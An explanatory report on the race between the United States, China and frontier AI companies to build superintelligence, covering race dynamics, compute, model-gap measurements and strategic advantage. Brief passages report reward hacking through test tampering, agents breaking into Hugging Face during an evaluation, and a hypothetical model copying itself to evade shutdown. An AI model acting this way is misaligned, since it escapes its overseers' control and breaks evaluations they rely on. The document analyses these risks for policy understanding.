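# The race between states and companies to build superintelligent AI, and its dangers

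## Superintelligence and the argument about a race

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far more capable than humans in nearly every cognitive field. Politicians and company heads, especially in the United States, speak of a race to build it first, usually with China as the rival. Most of them argue about who will win. Less has been written about whether racing itself makes disaster more likely for everyone, including the winner.

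### The terms

A chess program is narrow AI because it can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. An AGI could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and repair its software about as well as a good professional in each field. Superintelligence is far more capable than AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of frogs or fieldmice. Such a system might solve the open problems of a whole science in a week, when its researchers would have needed decades.

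An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by doing the research that improves AI, could quickly lead to superintelligence. A company's model might design its own successor, which then designs the next. If the first round takes twelve months and each later round takes half as long as the last, the rounds take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never reaches two years. But the halving is an assumption. If improvements get harder to find at the same pace as the models get better at finding them, every round takes twelve months and progress is steady.

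Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already have begun, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. They consider David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) among the strongest cases against such an explosion. They also cite James Fearon and Paul Scharre, who have both stressed that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes much.

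Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. This is difficult partly because reinforcement learning, a central training method, uses rewards that only approximate what people want, and capable systems often find ways to collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a system rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests. A deeper difficulty is that rewards shape what a system does without determining why it does it, so good behaviour in training may not carry over to the outside world. Rendall and colleagues cite a case from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in and concluded that August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*,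 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. For example, a company might order a model shut down and then discover copies of it running on servers in a dozen countries, under accounts that nobody can trace. The Hugging Face break-in fell short of this, because OpenAI found out and moved to contain its agents. Loss of control does not require malice or consciousness. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared humanity's possible position to that of ants whose hill is about to be flooded for a hydroelectric scheme by engineers who have nothing against ants. How likely this is remains an open question. Some philosophers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to arrive at good values on its own. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence on power-seeking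 AI in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that there is none.

### What makes a competition a race

A competition is a race when it has a finish line, most of the prize goes to whoever crosses first, and each rival speeds up because the others do. The most important measure in a race is the lead, the time by which one actor's capability is ahead of the next actor's. If the prize is large enough and goes to only one party, a lead of even a few weeks could be extremely valuable.

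An arms race has no finish line. Britain and Germany built battleships against each other from 1897 until war came in 1914, and no single ship could have won the contest for either. Each launch gave one side a relative advantage that the rival's next launch reduced. Patent races fit the definition of a race better, because the first to file gets the exclusive right, and laboratories hurry when they hear of each other's progress. But the law limits a patent's scope and duration, the losers can sell something else, and the patent gives its owner no power over them. In ordinary market competition, several firms profit at once, and a firm that releases its product a year late loses sales but may win them back.

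The leading companies are certainly in a market, but each of the three features that would make it a race is in dispute. If capability rises gradually, there may be no particular day on which anyone reaches superintelligence. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, raised this early on in comments that appear in *Superintelligence 28*, notes from an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He observed that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI will be easy to improve, and make less sense if building it is a long slog. The prize is also in doubt. Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent opponent, and others expect spies to steal any advantage soon after someone gains it.

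Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is racing, at least publicly. They do not find the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has loosened its own limits on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a country that thinks the winner will dominate the world. On this view, much of the race so far is talk. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race in newspaper ads, industry white papers and congressional hearings. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) distinguishes the risks of a race narrative from those of an actual race and assesses both. The narrative can lead to an actual race, because Beijing may feel compelled to compete if it hears often enough that Washington is racing.

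### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case that a race to superintelligence is destructive in itself runs as follows.

1. Only a few states and large firms have the means to be first.
2. They expect the winner to gain dominance.
3. They therefore trade safety for speed and treat each other as enemies.
4. This raises the chance of loss of control, of war and of misuse (people deliberately turning AI to harm).
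5. The danger is greater during the race than before it or after it.

The claim about means limits the race to a few players. It covers only those with the chips, electricity and staff to build AGI, including the frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, but a programme can aim to build AGI without having these resources.

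The expectation of dominance drives the argument. In its strongest form, the expected prize is a decisive strategic advantage, superiority great enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Superintelligence might not confer that advantage, but a race can still start if people in a position to start one believe it would. Some seem to. Donald Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted by Transformer, has called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

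An actor may skimp on safety without treating its rivals as enemies, and the reverse is also possible. Two companies can both rush their testing while their engineers stay on good terms, and two hostile governments can both be extremely careful. In his comments for the reading group, Brundage also doubted that the tradeoff between safety and capability is as simple as presented in the argument. Customers may reward careful companies, many researchers care about safety for its own sake, and an AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful.

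The claim that racing leads to catastrophe is causal, so it needs a comparison with what the same actors would do if they were not racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in June 2024. He argued that the United States should compete fiercely because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on alignment at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan assumes China would not attack first and Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little evidence that the current administration is interested in doing so.

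The argument's boldest premise is that the danger is greatest during the race phase, the period from when leading actors think superintelligence is within reach until one wins, they agree to stop, control is lost, or the technology is common. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by experts on technology and security, covers the related question of whether the greatest risks stem from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the rapid, competitive race. Someone could accept every other premise and still fear the aftermath more, for instance because the winner might found a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. It can also be hard to assign a disaster to one period. If a company in a hurry releases a misaligned system that causes a disaster five years after the race has ended, the harm occurs in the aftermath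 even though it results from the race.

Racing could be a grave mistake even if the claim about timing is false, because the first four premises do not depend on it. Those premises depend on one another, but each must be tested separately. A formal model can show that rational rivals would cut back on safety under certain assumptions. Evidence of whether people actually do so has to come from experiments, the history of earlier contests, and the record of the companies and governments now involved.

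### From Good's machine to the triple risk

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than the idea of a race to start one. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good argued that once a machine is good enough, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated to 1965), called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good favoured haste, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

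Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought competition into the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that bans would fail because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would leave it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous design. Vinge took these points as reasons to think that superhuman intelligence was inevitable if it was possible at all.

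Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treated the competition as a problem that people might solve. According to *Superintelligence 28*, he described a "race dynamic" in which several projects are close to success, the first will gain a great deal, and all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. The notes add that no project would take precautions, even without rivals, if they brought it no benefit. But a project that neglects safety entirely may win a world that is worth nothing, so it has its own reason to accept a somewhat lower chance of winning a better one. In many models, competition therefore leads to some safety, but less than the competitors would like. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked this out formally. Bostrom's remedy was to begin collaborating early, while nobody yet knows who stands to gain most.

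*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats the race as a separate cause of disaster, alongside malicious use, organisational accidents and rogue AIs. It classes the race as a structural cause because competitive pressure could push actors to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in nobody's interest. In this scheme, the race is an external condition that makes people less likely to catch a failure inside the technology, such as a rogue AI, in time.

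In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues described a race between the United States and China as a triple risk. A state that races may still be overtaken, since at most one side can win and neither is guaranteed to. Racing may also bring on a war, because it encourages states to automate nuclear decisions, makes the balance of power hard to judge and feeds the fear that the balance is about to shift. Finally, the two sides may lose control of the AI they build, which would harm all of humanity. Past arms races carried the first two risks, but loss of control is new. The risks also affect different people, which helps explain why the argument is so hard to settle. Being overtaken hurts the loser, so anyone who thinks mainly about that risk will want to race faster. War and loss of control would hurt the winner too, and if the premises hold, racing faster makes both risks worse.

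### How near it seems

The race phase begins when leading actors *think* superintelligence is within reach, so forecasts matter even when they are wrong, and some have been. Good thought it more likely than not that his machine would arrive in the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 experts put an even chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would then become over ten times faster within five years. That survey is now old for this field. Rendall and colleagues reported in October 2026 that forecasts have shortened quickly and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. A few say it is already here, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig,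 in a 2023 essay, and Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, in *Nature*, in 2026. These views differ partly because forecasters set different standards for "general". Forecasts of AGI are also not forecasts of superintelligence, which might follow quickly or slowly. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse thought a century's worth of technological progress in a decade likely if developers keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down. The sceptics expect factories and institutions to keep progress well below that pace.

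## Who could build it first

The argument's first premise is that only a few states and large firms have the means to build superintelligent AI first. Building it takes chips, electricity, money, skilled researchers, data and, increasingly, AI systems that do research. Some of these are much scarcer than others. A student can download a good part of the public internet, but only a handful of companies can fill a data centre with chips that need as much electricity as a large city.

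### What the inputs cost

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, to improve its outputs. AI chips do this arithmetic in parallel, and very fast memory beside each chip keeps it supplied with data. Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a chip from the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak speed by the H100's, so a chip twice as fast as the H100 counts as two.

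Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, found that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a company that held the record and then built nothing for 21 months would have an eighth of the new leader's capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by the electrical power available to their computing hardware. In November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, came first with about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee with 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should pass 2,200 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements.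 About one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order at the top may be wrong.

A site of this kind costs tens of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had a combined capital spending of $413 billion in 2025, up 84% in a year, with projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026. Even these companies are nearing the limit of what they can pay out of income. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that their capital spending, together with Oracle's, was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A developer also has to pay for the chips before it knows how good the model will be, and training costs the same whether a thousand people use the result or a billion. Both favour large companies, which can survive a failure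 and spread the cost of a success over many customers.

Researchers are scarce too, but a developer near the frontier needs surprisingly few of them. According to Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Researchers tend to go where there are chips to test their ideas on. Qian says Chinese companies struggle to hire people away from American ones partly because they are short of computing power and partly because they pay roughly an eighth as much.

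The value of data depends on the stage of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of general text, which most developers take from much the same parts of the internet. In post-training, developers train the model further on specialised material, such as programming tasks with checkable answers, which they have to buy or build. Qian cites SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, which estimates that post-training made up about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and projects a share of 55% in late 2026. If so, developers increasingly need money to get the data that matters most.

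AI that does research may do more than anything else to concentrate the field. A developer can use its best system before anyone outside sees it. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which it dates to May 2026, as unreleased. Human researchers take decades to train, but a company with spare chips can start another thousand copies of a model within hours. If the copies become good enough to replace researchers, the developer with the most chips will also have the largest research workforce.

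### The contestants

American companies lead on almost every input. US private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to the *2026 AI Index Report* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The main competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. They compete hard, but Anthropic depends on SpaceXAI for some of its computing. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI owns.

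Talent is the weakest part of the American position. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI found that the number moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. Researchers originally from China, the main rival, made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025, according to Qian. Of 100 such researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

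China is the only other country with several companies close to the frontier. The 23-fold ratio in private investment exaggerates its disadvantage, because Stanford HAI estimates that Chinese government funds put another $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. A contributor to the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks American companies invest only four to five times as much as Chinese ones. The state also builds infrastructure. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes a national computing programme under which China had 14 supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres by 2023, though many large data centres do work unrelated to training AI.

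China's main problem is chips. The telecommunications company Huawei runs an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia on its own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. Horinger has 18% as much power as Colossus 2 in the United States but only 7% as much computing capacity, so Colossus 2 gets roughly two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. If the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger will be even further behind by then.

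The shortage stems from manufacturing. AI chips need fast, high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026. It expects this gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. Multiplied together, these ratios put Nvidia's total output of computing power at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for some years whenever they can get them.

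China may get more American chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, estimates that if Washington allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. China's total computing power is also uncertain. Epoch AI's database of data centres covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, and ChinaTalk argues that Washington cannot find out how China uses its chips without making sellers check who their customers are. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters, or weights, on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats whether this is technically plausible as an open question. If the claim is true, Chinese chips are already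 good enough for large training runs, though costlier to use.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and many people expect this to win it the race. Qian disagrees, because almost two-thirds of Chinese electricity goes to industry and extra power doesn't help a developer that has no chips to run. The comparison between Horinger and Colossus 2 supports her for now, but her argument is weaker over a longer period. The contributor on CloudMatrix thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, when China might have mastered the most advanced chipmaking machines and American companies might be short of power.

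In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia has done little since to become that leader. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and the internet company Yandex both train language models, but no Russian model has reached the frontier, and none of the largest sites on Epoch AI's list is in Russia. Western sanctions have stopped Russia from legally buying the best chips since 2022, and China has too few to spare. Many Russian programmers also left after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia could disrupt a race with its nuclear weapons and skilled hackers, but it could win only by stealing a finished model and finding the chips to run it.

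Some small countries matter more than Russia because the supply of advanced AI chips depends on them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the finest patterns on these chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. None of these countries is likely to build superintelligence first, but each could slow down everyone else. Their role also makes them vulnerable. The Netherlands has restricted ASML's sales to China under American pressure, and a war over Taiwan would cut off American developers as well as Chinese ones.

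Other states have fewer resources for building it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company and most of its money are American. France has Mistral, whose Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored 146.8. NDTV reports one argument that countries such as India should build their own computing capacity and ways of evaluating AI instead of trying to replicate frontier models.

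### How many months apart

China is close behind the United States when the gap is measured by how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the follower's best one now. Epoch AI compared models using its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. It found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

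In the spring of 2026, tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the newest model from the Beijing company Z.ai, released in June, was about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. On cyber tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026. That put it about six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber.

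CAISI borrows its method from school testing, where an exam has to measure the pupils and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts ability into points, so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds on any given task about 14 times as good.

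The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement between measures. On 55 problems from a 2024 Princeton mathematics competition, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. Tests on which every good model scores near the maximum cannot reveal a gap, and the answers to public tests may be in a model's training data. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, its model looked only about two months behind. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out that DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of roughly three to six months in its technical paper.

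Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, compared very differently with the best American models in two evaluations. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline on Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences, where Kimi beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at designing web pages and other software that users see. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi trailed the strongest American models at cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the American models reached 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a browser engine, those models gained full control in 20 on average and Kimi in none. The study was preliminary and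 covered only cyber skills. But people judging a web page at a glance may not notice a weakness that shows up only in long, difficult tasks, which seem more relevant to a race to superintelligence.

Percentages can also mislead, because they don't show how long a rival would need to catch up. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead of its Chinese rivals in March 2026, a gap in score that could take a week or a year to close. All of these comparisons also leave out models that developers haven't released. If American companies hold back stronger systems for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is longer than the published one.

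Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed models, which only their developer can run in full, by a similar margin. Epoch AI put the gap at four months on average since January 2026, up slightly from its own earlier estimate of three. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a British estimate of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Because the best open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, this gap is close to a second measure of the gap between the countries, and it suggests that China's average lag of seven months since 2023 may overstate its current one. The four-month figure is also uncertain. It corresponds to eight points on the index, which would take nearly seven months at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the frontier's progress.

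The American lead over China in 2026 is probably best summarized as four to eight months. Whether that is comfortable depends on what the lead is for. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer.

### Could a small group get there first?

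The premise would be false if a small team could match the frontier cheaply, and there is evidence that costs fall fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Less than two years later, DeepSeek's R1 used about a fifth as many and scored 139 on the index, compared with GPT-4's 126. In November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. xAI's Grok 4 had scored 147 that July, with what Epoch AI guesses was over a hundred times as much computing. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model in the world when it came out, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than that on capital projects every three hours.

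However, most of these savings are available to the leaders too. A company with a hundred times as many chips can adopt a more efficient algorithm as soon as it learns of it, and use it on a larger scale. Figures for training costs also leave out most of a developer's spending, such as on failed experiments, specialised data and the chips that run the finished model. Qian reports that Chinese researchers are less free to test new ideas because they are short of computing power. The followers' models also keep growing. According to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. At one byte per parameter, storing a single copy would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and answering queries would require more.

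Open weights let a small group start from a strong model without paying to train it. The group would still start about four months behind, and to get ahead it would have to improve the model faster than companies with far more chips. Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one, has the same limit. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does worse in cyber than its other results would predict. Someone who stole the leader's newest weights would catch up at once, but would still need a great many chips to keep up.

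A small team might still discover a method so much better than current ones that modest hardware is enough, and keep it secret until its AI could improve itself. Nobody can rule this out, and it would be hard to see coming. But a team that needed to run many AI researchers to exploit its discovery would face the shortage of chips again, and no model from outside the well-funded American companies has led Epoch AI's index since 2023. For the next few years, the premise looks sound if it means "a few companies in two countries". On present trends, though, many others would have something similar within a year of the first.

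### Companies and governments

American AI companies are well ahead of their government, although people often speak of the United States and China as if each were a single contestant. Stanford HAI reports that the federal government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, or about a fourteenth of US private AI investment in 2025 alone. The government has no frontier model of its own. To compare the full abilities of American models with those of GLM-5.2, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used versions from OpenAI and Anthropic with some of the safeguards switched off.

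In a state-directed project, the government sets the goal, pays for the work and decides who takes part. The Manhattan Project worked this way, with companies such as DuPont as contractors. It cost about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. The four big American cloud companies together spent about that much every month in 2025, so a government that wanted to direct work on superintelligence could not simply outspend companies, as it could in 1942, and would need their chips and staff.

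The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission accepted this in its 2024 recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like" programme. It defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Defense Department would give their suppliers its highest priority rating, which moves an order to the front of the queue. Despite its name, the programme would be a public-private partnership in which the state pays and removes obstacles while the companies keep their models.

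A government could go further and nationalise a developer, taking ownership or control of it. No government has done this to a frontier AI company. Nationalising several rivals could allow the state to pool their chips and end the competition between them, which might leave more time for safety work. But many researchers might leave, and a foreign government would probably see this as the start of a military programme.

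In China, the state invests in AI companies and plans computing capacity, but competing private companies build the models. One of them, Z.ai, sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Qian notes that Chinese companies have little reason to share their data with each other. The Chinese government could probably merge its country's AI developers more easily than the US government could, whether or not China is aiming at superintelligence.

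On 4 October 2026, a few days after six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its stated task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It will not be a research laboratory (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*) or a conventional regulator (Eastern Eye, *Trump's AI power move*). An executive order of 29 September had already told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so the government's term covers systems that exist today.

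The Force is much less than the commission asked for. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. The choice of an intelligence chief may reflect how the White House sees the matter, as may Clayton's remark to the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". If the report leads the US government to pool the companies' chips and researchers, a contest among several American firms and their Chinese rivals could become one between two states.

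## What the winner would gain

Some leaders of the race expect the winner to dominate everyone else, which is the argument's second premise. How much risk the prize could justify depends on whether they are right.

### What counts as decisive

In 2014, Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to make "complete world domination" possible. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats the claim that AI could give a superpower such an advantage as a premise that needs its own defence.

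Domination requires more than a commercial lead or a temporary military advantage. A company with a commercial lead can charge more for its product, but its rivals keep their other businesses and their governments keep their armies. A temporary military advantage wins battles until the enemy learns to counter it. Britain first used tanks in September 1916, and within a year German troops were stopping them with armour-piercing bullets, wider trenches and field guns. A nuclear monopoly is a larger advantage, because its holder can destroy cities without nuclear retaliation, but it may still fall short of domination.

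A country that could conquer the world has a decisive strategic advantage under Bostrom's definition, even if it leaves other countries alone. This makes it hard to tell from history which countries had such an advantage, since a country that never dominated its rivals may have been either unable or unwilling to.

The Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires may be the closest historical example of a decisive technological advantage. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a thread from the online reading group on Bostrom's book, one commenter notes that a few hundred men with better technology twice defeated millions. Others object that disease was a major cause of the defeats and that many local people joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, replies that an AI could also win by advising one human faction against another. If so, a decisive advantage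 may depend on more than better weapons.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It also had the world's largest economy, and the war had left its factories intact. Yet in those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

One explanation for why the Americans did not use nuclear weapons to dominate the world is that they could have but chose not to. According to the business magazine Dialogue, they seriously discussed building up their arsenal, threatening a nuclear first strike, and carrying it out if necessary. In *Superintelligent takeover*, the magazine's editor, Ben Walker, says he thinks "quintessentially human considerations" held them back, and suggests that an AI system might face few such barriers.

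The other explanation is that the monopoly was never decisive. A commenter in the reading group points out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing, to Germany in 1941 and 1942. It also had good air defences, and it could have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. This explanation seems more likely for at least the first years, when the Americans had few bombs and could deliver them only by aircraft. Either way, the bomb gave the Americans much less control over other countries than its destructive power might suggest.

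A lead in AI might be worth more than the American lead in atomic weapons was, because AI, unlike a bomb, can help design its successor. But it would also be harder to detect. In 1949, paper filters on British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the American monopoly was over. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that there will be no equivalent way to detect superintelligence. If rivals didn't know that they had lost, the winner would have to demonstrate its power before it could coerce them.

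### How a short lead could become decisive

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor to automate AI research can turn even a small lead into one that nobody can overcome. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this process "intelligence recursion" and treats it as a path to "strategic monopoly". On this view, the leader would put its automated researchers to work on weapons, hacking and industry, and could dictate terms to its rivals if they could not respond before the results were in use.

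Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) gives the fullest account of how the winner would gain a military advantage. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best humans, making a century of military progress in less than a decade. His main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

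He believes even nuclear weapons would not protect the loser. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If the intelligence explosion is fast, he thinks a lead of only months might be enough, because the first superintelligent systems could shut down a rival's forces by hacking alone.

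The Gulf War only partly supports the claim that superintelligence would let the winner dominate its rivals. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's trained soldiers already had its technology when the war began. Saddam Hussein also stayed in power for another 12 years after losing the war, and when the United States did occupy Iraq, it struggled to control the country. But the United States had no automated police or occupation force, and Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide both.

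### What four months are worth

Automating research might turn a small lead into a large one. In an example with illustrative numbers, two developers progress at the same pace, and one is four months ahead. The leader automates its research and begins to progress ten times as fast. The follower does the same four months later. By then the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace, so the follower is more than three years' work behind.

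Measured in time, though, the lead is still four months. If the follower now also moves ten times as fast, it will reach the leader's present position in four months. Even if progress keeps accelerating and the gap in capability widens, the follower will always arrive four months later, as long as both developers go through the same stages at the same speed. The lead grows only if the leader has something the follower lacks, such as more chips, or uses its four months to hold the follower back.

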